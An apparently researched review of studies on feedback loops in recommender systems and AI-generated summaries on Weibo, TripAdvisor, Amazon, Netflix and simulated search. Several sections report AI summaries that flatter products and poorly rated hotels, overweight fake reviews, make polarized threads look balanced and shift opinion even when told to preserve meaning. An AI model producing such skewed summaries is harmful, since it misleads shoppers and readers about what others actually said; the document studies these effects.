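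Continually showing some items at random helped, as did adding new items at a steady rate. But small amounts of randomness could backfire by helping an accurate system discover items that were even more self-reinforcing. New topics constantly appear on social networks, which may protect trending lists from this kind of narrowing, but a single hotel's reviews lack that protection.

These simulations helped identify possible problems, but they are weak evidence that those problems occur in practice. Jiang and colleagues built self-reinforcing interests into their simulation, so they could only measure how quickly different systems would exploit them. The recommenders also come from an earlier generation of machine learning. Large platforms have since moved to systems that model sequences of behavior, some of them built on foundation models (large general-purpose networks).

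### A newer simulation changes its answer

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started a simulation with regular retraining from real Amazon purchases. They reported that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on a few popular items. For example, if people who used to buy only their own favorites all start buying the same ten bestsellers too, each person buys a wider range of items, but their purchases overlap more.

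A few months later, the same team revised part of this conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which adds music listening data from Last.fm. Simulated users who followed recommendations more often did make more diverse choices. But when the researchers held that rate constant and tracked the loop over time, individual diversity fell under every recommender they tested. Total demand often became more concentrated, although this varied between recommenders and between shopping and music.

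How often users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of diversity, not how it changed over time. This raises doubts about whether the recommenders caused the decline, because if they had, users who relied on them more should have narrowed their choices faster. Another possible cause is how the simulated users chose for themselves, from a set in which 40% of items were popular with everyone, 40% were ones they had often chosen before, and 20% were unfamiliar. Users who choose this way might narrow their choices even without recommendations.

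### Do real platforms behave this way?

Results from field studies are more mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens, in which both the recommended films and the films people watched became less diverse over time. They also cite a 2015 study of Facebook, in which people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. They considered this consistent with their theory that a recommender can speed up or slow down a process that depends on the user.

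The largest recent experiment found that better recommendations made viewing less concentrated. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied about 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while others received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improvements led people to watch more and rely more on recommendations. They also shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

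Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data about a user's tastes. As the technology improves, it needs less data to predict that someone would prefer a moderately popular title. The improvement does little for hits, which the system already matches well, or for obscure titles, which still generate too little data and which few people would choose anyway. On this account, much of the concentration in older systems came from poor predictions, which is almost the opposite of Jiang and colleagues' warning about accurate predictions.

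The two findings can both be right because they concern different kinds of change. Jiang and colleagues followed how one user's interests changed over thousands of rounds. The Netflix experiment lasted two months and measured how viewing was distributed across the whole catalog. Each user's interests could narrow while users as a group spread their viewing over more titles. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Holtz and colleagues as evidence that recommendations reduce diversity, while Aridor and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that personalization spreads consumption across products.

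The Netflix experiment also compared a newer recommender with an older one, so it doesn't measure how much popularity recommendations create in total. About 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from a recommendation, but people would have found some of those titles anyway. All the researchers worked for Netflix, which gave them access to an experiment that outsiders could not have run, but the company also had an interest in the results.

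A better way to measure this influence is to randomly change what people see, as researchers have also done by reordering search results. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes such an experiment at Netflix. For five weeks, Netflix gave extra exposure to a different category of titles, such as films instead of series, in each of eight groups of about a million users. Comparing the groups shows how much of a title's viewing comes from its display and which other titles lose viewers as a result. Netflix used the experiment to check a statistical model of recommendations' effects, so a platform with AI summaries could plausibly do the same for topics.

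### User choice can also preserve the effect

Users' choices may result from earlier recommendations, so a loop is not necessarily harmless even if those choices matter more than the algorithm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active users of X in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports nearly 5,000 participants.

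Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off did not have a comparable effect in reverse. One reason was that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists. They kept following them afterward, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows.

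This may help explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found little change in political attitudes when researchers switched the algorithm off. The participants had already used an algorithmic feed, and the experiments could not determine whether that exposure had a lasting effect. Tests of a trending list could have the same problem. If a platform hid the list for a week and counted the remaining posts as outside interest, the count would include posts by people who had found their topics, and the accounts they follow, through the list in previous months. The platform would then overestimate outside interest and underestimate the list's influence.

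## How does an AI summary change the signal, and how do readers respond?

A trending list could show only that people were discussing Klay Thompson, but Grok's summary also supplied a reason. A model that adds text to a list can change the signal in several ways. It selects which points to include and chooses a tone, and it may also give a cause for events or invent something that no post contains. Suppose 40 of a hotel's reviews praise the breakfast and 10 complain about noise. The summary "Guests like the breakfast but find the hotel noisy" gives the two points equal weight, and "noisy because of the bar next door" may come from a single review. A list mostly affects how much people post about a topic, while a summary can also affect what they write.

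### How often the tone changes

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often a summary's tone differs from its source's. They had six language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

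For reviews, the rate ranged from 14.5% for Llama-3-8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered four models and gave an average of 21.86%. The two models added later were newer, but they changed the tone of more than 40% of the interviews and raised the average. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures may not hold for the models platforms use now.

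Labeling errors probably account for some of the differences. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If the model made independent errors on 8% of originals and 8% of summaries, the labels would differ in up to 15% of pairs even if every summary were faithful. It probably makes many of the same errors on a text and its summary, which would lower that figure. Still, the lowest rates for reviews were around 15%, so labeling errors could explain much of the difference in those cases.

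It is hard to decide what counts as a change. In one example, a customer liked a tablet's apps and price but was returning it because it had too little storage. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the apps, listed the faults and said that the customer was returning the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative, but many shoppers would call the summary fair. A peer reviewer objected that shifts like this could be reasonable editorial judgment, and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that a review's summary should keep the writer's sentiment, and that platforms could not use human summarizers at that scale. Both points are reasonable, but without human summaries we can't tell how much of the change comes from language models and how much from shortening a text.

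The direction of a change in sentiment matters more for a loop than how often it happens. In the earlier version's results for reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Measurements on Weibo and TripAdvisor, however, point toward more positive summaries. In interviews, changes from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative were both common.

The models also sometimes gave more weight to the beginning of a text. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the first third of its source than to the middle third. Alessa and colleagues tested only single texts, but if models treat a batch of posts the same way, the order in which a platform supplies them could affect the summary. Putting the most-liked posts first, for example, would then give extra weight to whatever was already popular.

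### The purchase experiment

Alessa and colleagues then tested whether a change in tone affects decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, although the university and the paper's abstract both describe it as "32% more likely".

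The experiment is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but it does not show that AI summaries raise sales by a third. It used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and the university says the researchers picked extreme examples. In the earlier version's data, about 4% of review summaries did this. If all the other summaries had no effect on purchases, the average effect would be little more than one percentage point. It could be negative, because summaries that make positive reviews sound neutral presumably discourage some buyers. Participants were willing to pay only 4.5% more after reading the distorted summaries.

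### How far search summaries move opinions

Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 participants mock search pages about health topics and found smaller effects. Some summaries stressed benefits and others stressed harms, and both kinds moved attitudes toward their stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A typical person who saw a summary therefore held an attitude closer to its stance than about 60% of those who didn't see one, compared with 50% if summaries had no effect.

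Summaries about harms also changed people's intentions and their support for policies, while summaries about benefits had no statistically significant effect on either. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that warnings persuade better than reassurance.

Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI more. Opinions on new topics may therefore be especially easy to influence, because few readers know enough to disagree with the first summary they see. A summary can also influence readers without being deliberately slanted. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions.

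### The first source has an advantage

Readers of review sites can check a summary against the reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 278 participants and four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then whichever of the two they had not yet seen. After each step, they rated the product on a five-point scale and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers made positive and negative versions of real Amazon summaries by reversing each judgment, so both covered the same features.

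The table shows how far the summary moved people's opinions in its own direction, in points on the five-point scale. The figures are calculated from the researchers' fitted model for a person whose previous rating was average.

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, and both kinds had more influence when people read them first. The rating scale may explain part of the gap between positive and negative summaries, because someone who already likes a product after reading the seller's description has more room to lower the rating than to raise it.

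Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. The reviews moved opinions 0.67 points more when they disagreed with the summary than when they agreed with it. For the summary, the difference was only 0.08 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source acts as an *anchor*, an early impression that pulls later judgments toward it, and that only customer reviews could displace an anchor.

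Anchoring is one possible explanation for the effect of order. Another is that the first evidence about a product should move a sensible reader more than later evidence, because the reader has less to weigh it against. But that doesn't explain why customer reviews kept their influence when they came second. Some participants wrote that they trusted people over AI, and others may have thought that a summary added little to reviews they had just read.

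People also misjudged how much the summary had affected them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28% of cases. A platform that asked users whether summaries influence them would probably underestimate the feedback.

Participants in this experiment had to read both sources. On Amazon, the summary comes first and shoppers can decide without reading any reviews, so the correction seen in the experiment may often not happen. But the reversed summaries were more one-sided than most real ones, so the experiment probably overstates how much summaries usually influence readers.

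### Percentages and narratives

Summaries on social networks often mainly describe other users' opinions. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting these opinions to 144 participants who read simulated discussion threads, either as the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed or as a text summary of the discussion's main narratives. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, GPT-4.5 wrote the threads in the style of Reddit, making some civil and some toxic.

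Showing people percentages made them conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. If they then write comments that reflect their new opinions, the majority's percentage in the next summary will be higher. Herbert Simon considered this bandwagon effect in election forecasts.

Text summaries made polarized threads look more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less. A summary can easily make a thread look balanced by giving each side a sentence. If 80 comments support a proposal and 20 oppose it, "some users support the plan, while others worry about the cost" is true but hides the majority. A text summary might therefore weaken the feedback on opinions, but only by misleading readers about what other people think.

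Neither format significantly changed people's willingness to join the discussion, although the tone of the thread did. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* found that people who saw a summary engaged less but wrote better comments. The two results may still be compatible, because willingness to engage is different from engagement itself, and an experiment with 144 people could miss a modest decline.

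### What happens when models rewrite the same text repeatedly

A small change in tone may not matter once, but in a loop the next summary can start from text that the last one influenced. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version of this, with language models and no people. They passed texts along chains of models, each of which read the previous version and wrote a new one. Biases too small to matter in one output could build up over a chain and pull texts toward an *attractor*, a state that texts approach from different starting points. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length.

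Random changes tend to cancel out over many rewrites, but changes in a consistent direction add up. Suppose each rewrite moves a text's tone 5% of the remaining way toward the model's typical tone. A reader would hardly notice the change from one rewrite, but after 14 the text would be about halfway there, and after 45 it would be 90% of the way.

An average across many topics can hide this kind of consistent shift. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* found that summaries usually reduced political slant, but the remaining shifts depended on the subject. On gender and diversity, 14% of neutral articles received left-leaning summaries and 3% received right-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, 45% of left-leaning articles received neutral summaries, compared with 33% of right-leaning articles. These shifts partly offset each other in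 an overall average, but a feedback loop on one topic would repeat the same shift each time.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker with the version at step 101 of a long chain. Readers rated the original's balance at 6.46 out of 7 and the later version's at 4.46. They also considered safety concerns more important after reading the later version. But their average support for hosting the speaker barely changed, from 4.84 to 4.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even a large change in how a text presents an issue may therefore not change readers' positions.

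Telling a model to preserve a post's meaning may not prevent drift. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of language models with a theoretical analysis of how opinions spread. The models changed the direction of posts on contested topics even with that instruction, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026). The team concluded that such small shifts could accumulate across a network and move broader opinion.

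### Adding people to the chain

Most people who post in a summary loop know something that the last summary didn't tell them. A simple model shows how much this helps. Let *g* be the feedback strength for tone, and let *d* be the fraction of the distance that each summary moves toward the model's preferred tone:

*tone of posts = (1 − g) × people's own tone + g × tone of last summary*

*tone of summary = (1 − d) × tone of posts + d × model's preferred tone*

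At the stable point, the summary's tone is a weighted average of people's own tone and the model's preferred one. The weight on the model's preference is *d*/(1 − (1 − *d*)*g*). When *d* is 5%, that weight is 5% if readers ignore the summaries. It rises to about 10% when *g* is 0.5, 34% when *g* is 0.9, and 51% when *g* is 0.95. It reaches 100% only when *g* is 1, as in a chain without people. Moderate outside input therefore keeps a small bias small, but strong feedback can raise the weight on the model's preference to about half.

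Researchers can estimate *d* in a laboratory by comparing summaries with their sources, but the experiments on readers don't measure *g*. The tests with reviews, search pages and discussion threads used material fixed in advance, so no participant's reaction could change what the next one read. Most of these tests also measured opinions immediately after one short exposure. A live loop depends on who posts, and those people may differ from the average reader. If they tend to know more about the topic, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that some summaries would influence them less, and posts would change less than opinions do.

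An experiment could measure this feedback by running several copies of the same discussion, as the Music Lab did with songs. Each copy would start with the same posts but a different first summary, and a model would write a new summary after every batch of comments. Convergence between the copies would mean that participants' own views outweighed the first summary, whereas lasting differences would mean that the first summary had locked in the direction of the discussion.

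## Has the full loop been measured on live platforms?

Researchers have measured parts of the summary loop on Weibo, TripAdvisor and Amazon, but none of their studies has measured the whole loop. The studies compare summaries with the posts they describe, or compare posts from before and after summaries appeared. Because they cover real users who were free to ignore the summary, their results are more realistic than those of the laboratory experiments, but the causes are harder to establish.

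### Weibo's summaries were far more positive than its posts

In *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Liu and Zhang studied hashtags that reached Weibo's trending list in November 2024. They collected the AI summaries of 2,421 hashtags, the reference posts those summaries drew on, and about 644,000 posts in all. They used a language model to score the sentiment of each text, on a scale that usually runs from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

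The average was 0.39 for all posts, 0.45 for the reference posts and 1.04 for the summaries. Selecting the reference posts therefore added 0.06, and writing the summaries added 0.59. If these figures are right, giving the model a more representative sample would remove less than a tenth of the bias.

The evidence that the selection is biased is also weaker. Liu and Zhang found a statistically significant difference between the reference posts and all posts for 1,939 hashtags (80%). But their test treated the median of about nine reference posts as exact. If sentiment scores follow a bell curve, nine posts picked at random would produce a "significant" difference for roughly three quarters of hashtags. The difference in averages is better evidence, because random errors should mostly cancel out across thousands of hashtags.

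Liu and Zhang link the positive tone partly to China's regulation of online discussion, which includes official campaigns to promote "positive energy", so the bias could easily be smaller on platforms outside China.

### Later posts on Weibo did not detectably follow

The tone of posts on a topic changes as news develops, with or without a summary. A *difference-in-differences* design accounts for this by comparing the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose average sentiment rises from 0.40 to 0.50 on hashtags with summaries, and from 0.30 to 0.38 on hashtags without them. The estimated effect of the summaries is then 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. The groups don't need to start at the same level, but the design assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without summaries.

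Liu and Zhang compared 2,209 hashtags that had summaries with 2,728 that did not. For each hashtag, they compared posts from up to three days before its last appearance on the trending list, including that day, with posts from the three days after. They analyzed positive and negative summaries separately so that opposite effects would not cancel out.

Neither positive nor negative summaries had a detectable effect on sentiment. Relative to hashtags without summaries, sentiment fell by 0.041 where the summary was positive and rose by 0.013 where it was negative, with standard errors of 0.041 and 0.059. The results barely changed when the researchers matched similar hashtags or left out those that had trended more than once.

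This puts a fairly tight limit on the average effect of positive summaries. Within the 95% margin of error, posts' scores could have risen by at most 0.04, while summaries scored 0.65 above the posts on average. Posts therefore probably moved no more than about 6% of the way toward the summaries.

But this doesn't show that people who read a summary ignored its tone. If 5% of the people posting had read it and copied its tone exactly, average sentiment would have risen by only 0.03. Readership that low is plausible because the summaries were still in a collapsed box at the time.

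The timing was also approximate. Weibo usually added the summary on the day a hashtag reached the trending list, but the researchers' "after" period began after the hashtag's last appearance there. Some posts written in response to a summary probably counted as "before", and the "after" posts came from the tail end of the discussion. Both problems would make an effect harder to detect.

Sorting hashtags by the tone of their summaries could also hide a small effect. An unusually cheerful early discussion is more likely to produce a positive summary, and the discussion would tend to become less cheerful later even if nobody read the summary. Similarly, discussions with negative summaries would tend to become less negative. Both estimates are in the direction this would produce, although either could be due to chance.

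Weibo hashtags with summaries had about 271 posts each, compared with 146 for those without. Weibo created summaries only where enough users had requested them, so the difference probably reflects which topics were already popular. Liu and Zhang did not test whether summaries changed the number of posts.

### TripAdvisor's summaries favored poorly rated hotels

TripAdvisor puts its summary at the top of a hotel's review page. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared the summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 reviews from the preceding year. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the reviews averaged 0.71 and the summaries 0.94. The gap was larger for hotels with few reviews and for poorly rated hotels, where it reached about 0.45. The summaries also varied less than the reviews, so they made hotels look more alike.

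In a critique of the study, Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, asked whether the result would hold with other measures of sentiment. Quan and Shen used VADER, a program that adds up the scores of the emotional words in a text and then squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1:

*score = total / √(total² + 15)*

This formula can create a gap even when the summary doesn't exaggerate. A review whose only emotional word is worth 2 points scores 0.46. A summary that accurately repeats the praise from five such reviews totals 10 points and scores 0.93. But combining opinions should not make a mostly negative set of reviews look positive, so this explanation is less convincing for the worst hotels.

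The scale's upper limit also affects the comparison between hotels. If a hotel's reviews average 0.9, its summary can exceed them by at most 0.1, so the hotels with the best reviews were bound to show small gaps. Holtz also objected to drawing general conclusions about AI from one platform and one summarizer, and suggested testing different models and instructions.

### After the summaries appeared, people wrote fewer reviews

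TripAdvisor introduced summaries for selected hotels in November 2023, while Expedia had none. Cheng, Gao and colleagues used this difference in *The Effect of Review Summary* to study 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York that had reviews on both sites. They compared how each hotel's reviews changed on TripAdvisor and on Expedia over the three months before and after the launch. A renovation or a bad manager should affect a hotel's reviews on both sites, so the comparison accounts for such changes, but not for anything else that changed only on TripAdvisor.

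The table shows the estimated effects, with 95% ranges calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Outcome on TripAdvisor | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per month | 18% fewer | 14% to 22% fewer |
| Average rating | 0.056 points higher | 0.007 to 0.105 points higher |
| Length of reviews | 4% shorter | 8% shorter to no change |
| Share of strongly negative reviews | 1.2 percentage points lower | 0.2 to 2.2 points lower |

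The fall in the number of reviews is the clearest result. It was larger for hotels whose summaries were easier to read (21% vs. 14%) or drew on more reviews (22% vs. 13%). Cheng and colleagues interpret this as *substitution*, meaning that people see less reason to write a review when the summary already covers what they would have written. The feedback on volume would then be negative, as it seemed to be for comments in the social media experiments.

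Cheng and colleagues also conclude that the decline came mainly from strongly negative reviews, but their figures don't support this. Suppose 10 of every 100 reviews were strongly negative before the launch. An 18% fall leaves 82 reviews. If the strongly negative share drops 1.2 points, from 10% to 8.8%, about 7 of those 82 are strongly negative. Only about 3 of the 18 missing reviews would then have been strongly negative.

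Losing those few strongly negative reviews could still explain most of the rise in ratings. If a strongly negative review gives one star and the others average about four, reducing the share of such reviews by 1.2 percentage points raises the average by about 0.04 stars. Their share fell more at lower-class hotels (2.1 points, against 0.4 at higher-class hotels), which the summaries also seem to flatter most.

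The remaining reviews became more similar to the summaries in topic, sentiment, length and reading level. Cheng and colleagues call this a *learning effect*, in which people imitate the summary. But the changes were very small. Topic similarity rose by 0.007 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The effect was statistically significant only for novice reviewers, but the estimates for the two groups were almost the same (0.006 and 0.005), so this is weak evidence that novices imitate more.

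The similarity could also arise because the reviews shaped the summaries. TripAdvisor's summaries draw on recent reviews, so if the site updated a summary after the launch, the summary would resemble the new reviews even if no reviewer had read it.

### Imitation or happier guests?

In *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) again compared TripAdvisor with Expedia, but this time they attribute the higher ratings to better matches between guests and hotels. A traveler who learns from a summary that a hotel is noisy can book somewhere else, which leaves the hotel with guests who mind noise less. Ratings also varied less, and unsatisfactory stays became less common. The researchers report no imitation of the summaries, which is hard to reconcile with the learning effect in their other paper.

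If guests imitate an overly positive summary when they write reviews, the reviews become less accurate and the next summary is based on them. If guests are instead choosing hotels that suit them better, the reviews become more positive because their stays have improved, and the next summary should reflect that.

Guests who booked before the launch but wrote their reviews afterward could help separate imitation from better matching, because they might have imitated the summary but couldn't have used it to choose the hotel. If their ratings rose as much as everyone else's, better matching could not be the main cause.

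### How a small bias could build up

Quan and Shen measured how summaries differ from reviews, and Cheng and colleagues measured how reviews changed after summaries appeared. The studies cover both halves of a loop on the same platform, but with different samples of hotels and data collected up to two years apart. An illustration shows what could happen if both effects occurred together.

The previous section's model had each summary move part of the way toward a preferred tone. Suppose instead that each summary is more positive than the reviews it describes by a fixed amount *d*, and that new reviews again take a share *w* of their tone from it. If the current reviews are too positive by *b*, the summary is too positive by *b* + *d*, and the next reviews are too positive by *w*(*b* + *d*). The bias stops growing when this equals *b*:

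*lasting bias in reviews = wd / (1 − w)*

If *d* is 0.23, as in Quan and Shen's gap, the lasting bias in the reviews is about 0.06 when *w* is 0.2 and 0.23 when *w* is 0.5. The summary adds its own bias of 0.23 to that, so it is too positive by 0.29 or 0.46.

Comparing summaries with current reviews can't reveal bias that summaries have already introduced into the reviews. The reviews in Quan and Shen's sample date from at least a year after TripAdvisor launched its summaries, so the loop may already have influenced them. The table shows what the reviews' score would have been without summaries, assuming the loop had settled at the scores Quan and Shen observed.

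| Share of tone taken from the summary (*w*) | Reviews without summaries | Observed reviews | Observed summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

All three rows fit the observations equally well, so an audit that finds the same gap every year doesn't prove that the reviews have stayed accurate.

On Weibo, the limit of 6% implies a much weaker loop, at least in late 2024. With a *w* of 0.06 and a *d* of 0.65, the lasting bias in posts would be only about 0.04. The summaries could therefore have been badly biased without much harm to the discussion, because little of their tone reached the next posts.

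### Studies of shopping and travel sites disagree

Summaries don't seem to reduce the number of reviews everywhere. In *Amplifying or Muting?*, a difference-in-differences study of women's sweaters on Amazon, Sun and Tong (2026) found that AI summaries increased the number of later reviews but had no significant effect on ratings. When the information was controversial, the increase in reviews was larger and the effect on ratings was more negative.

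This is the opposite of the 18% fall on TripAdvisor, but the two results may not conflict. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) cites work showing that AI summaries increase purchase rates, and more buyers can mean more reviews. If sales rise by 20% and each buyer becomes 10% less likely to write a review, the number of reviews still rises by 8%. Researchers would need to count reviews per buyer to separate the two effects.

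Findings also differ on how summaries affect what people write. Liu and Zhang report that Alavi and Nozari found a narrower range of topics in later reviews and attributed it to anchoring on the summary. Su and colleagues found that reviews became richer in content, and suggested that people put more into them after the summaries showed them their reviews could have an influence.

Both could be true, because individual reviews can become richer while the whole set becomes less diverse. Suppose one buyer of a sweater mentions the zip, another the color, a third the smell and a fourth the sleeves. After reading a summary, the next four buyers all write about fit and fabric. Each review now covers two topics instead of one, but the set covers two instead of four. The next summary would have fewer topics to draw on.

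In some cases, people seem to avoid repeating the summary. In *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied two large travel sites in China. When summaries covered only text, a larger share of reviews included photos, and the content of text-only reviews became more novel. When summaries also covered photos, a larger share of reviews were text-only, and the photos people still posted became more novel. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people wanted their contributions to stand out from the summary.

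If people also pushed back against a summary's tone, *w* would be negative. With a *w* of −0.2 and a *d* of 0.23, reviews would end up about 0.04 too negative, and the summary would be slightly more accurate than if nobody had read it. But reviews can add new content without changing the tone. A guest could praise the rooftop bar because the summary had left it out, which would make the reviews more varied but just as positive.

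### Fake reviews get extra weight

The summary loop also gives sellers a reason to manipulate the signal. Amazon's summarizer first extracts keywords for topics that many reviews mention, then measures sentiment on each topic using only the reviews that mention it. A small language model turns the results into a paragraph. An unusual complaint may therefore have no influence on the summary.

Fake reviewers tend to write general praise because they know little about the product, so their reviews often resemble one another. Zhai and Ching tested whether this similarity gives fake reviews more influence. They classified a five-star review as fake if a known fake reviewer wrote it for a seller known to buy reviews. Fake reviews mentioned an average of 0.40 Amazon keywords each, compared with 0.21 for authentic ones. At those rates, if 20 of a product's 100 reviews were fake, those 20 would supply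 about a third of the keyword mentions.

Length explains part of the difference. Fake reviews averaged 58 words and authentic five-star reviews averaged 43, so the fake ones had more room to mention keywords. Per 100 words, the fake ones mentioned 0.69 keywords and the authentic five-star ones 0.59, a much smaller gap. But a summarizer that counts mentions still gives longer reviews more weight.

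Zhai and Ching also examined thousands of products that Amazon currently sells, identifying suspicious ones with grades from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews. Suspicious products had more positive summaries than products with similar ratings on the same page of search results. The difference was about 0.11 stars when a language model estimated a rating from each summary. After Amazon introduced summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by about 20% relative to comparable products, with a 95% range of roughly 6% to 33%.

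The grades may exaggerate the connection. RateBud's grades depend partly on the content of reviews, so repetitive reviews could both lower a product's grade and mention more keywords. The grades also describe products on sale in 2025, while the sales data end in 2024, so the grades may not show who was buying reviews when the summaries first appeared. The evidence that individual fake reviews mention more keywords doesn't depend on RateBud and is stronger.

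If fake reviews influence the summary more than authentic ones do, buying them becomes more worthwhile, and sellers may buy more. Customers who buy a bad product because of its summary can counter this by writing negative reviews. But a specific complaint, such as a strap that broke on the second day, may not match any of the extracted keywords. Zhai and Ching measured sales but not the reviews that followed, so we don't know how well this check works.

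### No study has observed the second turn

No study has yet observed how people's reactions to one summary change the next one. Liu and Zhang compared each Weibo hashtag with a single summary, and Zhai and Ching collected Amazon's summaries on one day. Cheng and colleagues tracked reviews before and after TripAdvisor launched its summaries, but did not track later updates to them.

To observe this link, researchers would need successive versions of a summary and the posts that each version drew on. They could then look for a claim that a model introduced in one version, check whether people began repeating it, and see whether their posts helped put it in the next version. They would also need a holdout, because people might have learned the same thing from the event itself or from their own hotel stay.

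A commercial platform can withhold summaries from users at random. Holtz describes a long-running experiment by Choi and colleagues on an Asian car sales website. Some users saw no summary, while others saw summaries that varied in tone and in whether they were labeled as written by a human or an AI. But the experiment measured consultations and purchases, so it can't show what buyers later wrote.

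The effect of a first summary may also differ from the effect of later ones. If people copy a summary's wording at first but then learn to ignore it, measurements from the three months after TripAdvisor launched its summaries would overstate the long-run feedback. The feedback could instead grow stronger if new users who have never seen a review page without a summary take its topics and tone as the normal way to write a review.

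## What happens when AI systems read or train on text that came from their own summaries?

Researchers can follow the summary loop through many rounds in simulations. Most of these simulations leave out the people who would react to a summary and give a model text based on its own earlier answers, either to read when it answers a question or to train on.

### A simulated search loop

In *RAG Collapse* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Druck and Smith (2026) simulated the retrieval version of the loop. They took 1,019 questions, most asking for comparisons, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" For each question, they gave a model web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026, and the model wrote ten answers. The model then expanded one or more of these answers into online articles, which became sources for the next ten answers.

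The table shows the three designs and their results for one model, GPT-5.2 Chat. For comparison questions, the answers count as collapsed when all ten name exactly the same things. For open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, they count as collapsed when every pair the researchers checked has essentially the same meaning.

| Design | What happens each round | Rounds | Comparison questions collapsed at the end | Open questions collapsed at the end |
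|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | The model's articles replace every source | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original source | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One article joins a pool, and a search picks ten excerpts | 30 | 77% | 75% |

Across all 1,528 runs, which also included models from Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse. The reported rates imply that 126 runs (8%) had already collapsed before the model read any of its own text. Even if all 126 stayed collapsed, about 78% of the others collapsed later. Druck and Smith also report that answers did not collapse in a control with no added articles by the model, but they give no figures for it.

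On the Twitch question, some streamers appeared in all of the first ten answers and others in only one or two. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different streamers survived each time, a clear case of lock-in. The variety in the first answers came partly from the random way models choose words, so losing it doesn't necessarily mean losing information. But someone who asks twice and gets the same list could easily take the repetition as a sign that the list is right.

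### Why one page can be enough

Collapse often began with a single page. In Replace One, the share of comparison questions with collapsed answers rose from 3% to 23% after one model-written article replaced one of the five to ten original sources. Replacing every source raised the share only to 29%.

One reason is that the model cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original sources that were probably AI-generated and 7.4% for those that were probably human-written. An article by the model was therefore cited nearly five times as often as an average original source. If that ratio held when one in five sources came from the model, those sources would receive about 54% of the citations. The earlier result that fresh text stabilizes retraining assumes that every text counts equally, so it would be too optimistic here.

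The model's articles also answered the question more directly than the original pages did. To account for this, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate each source on eight qualities. Among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model's own articles still had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the others. They suggest that models favor their own writing, which earlier research had also found.

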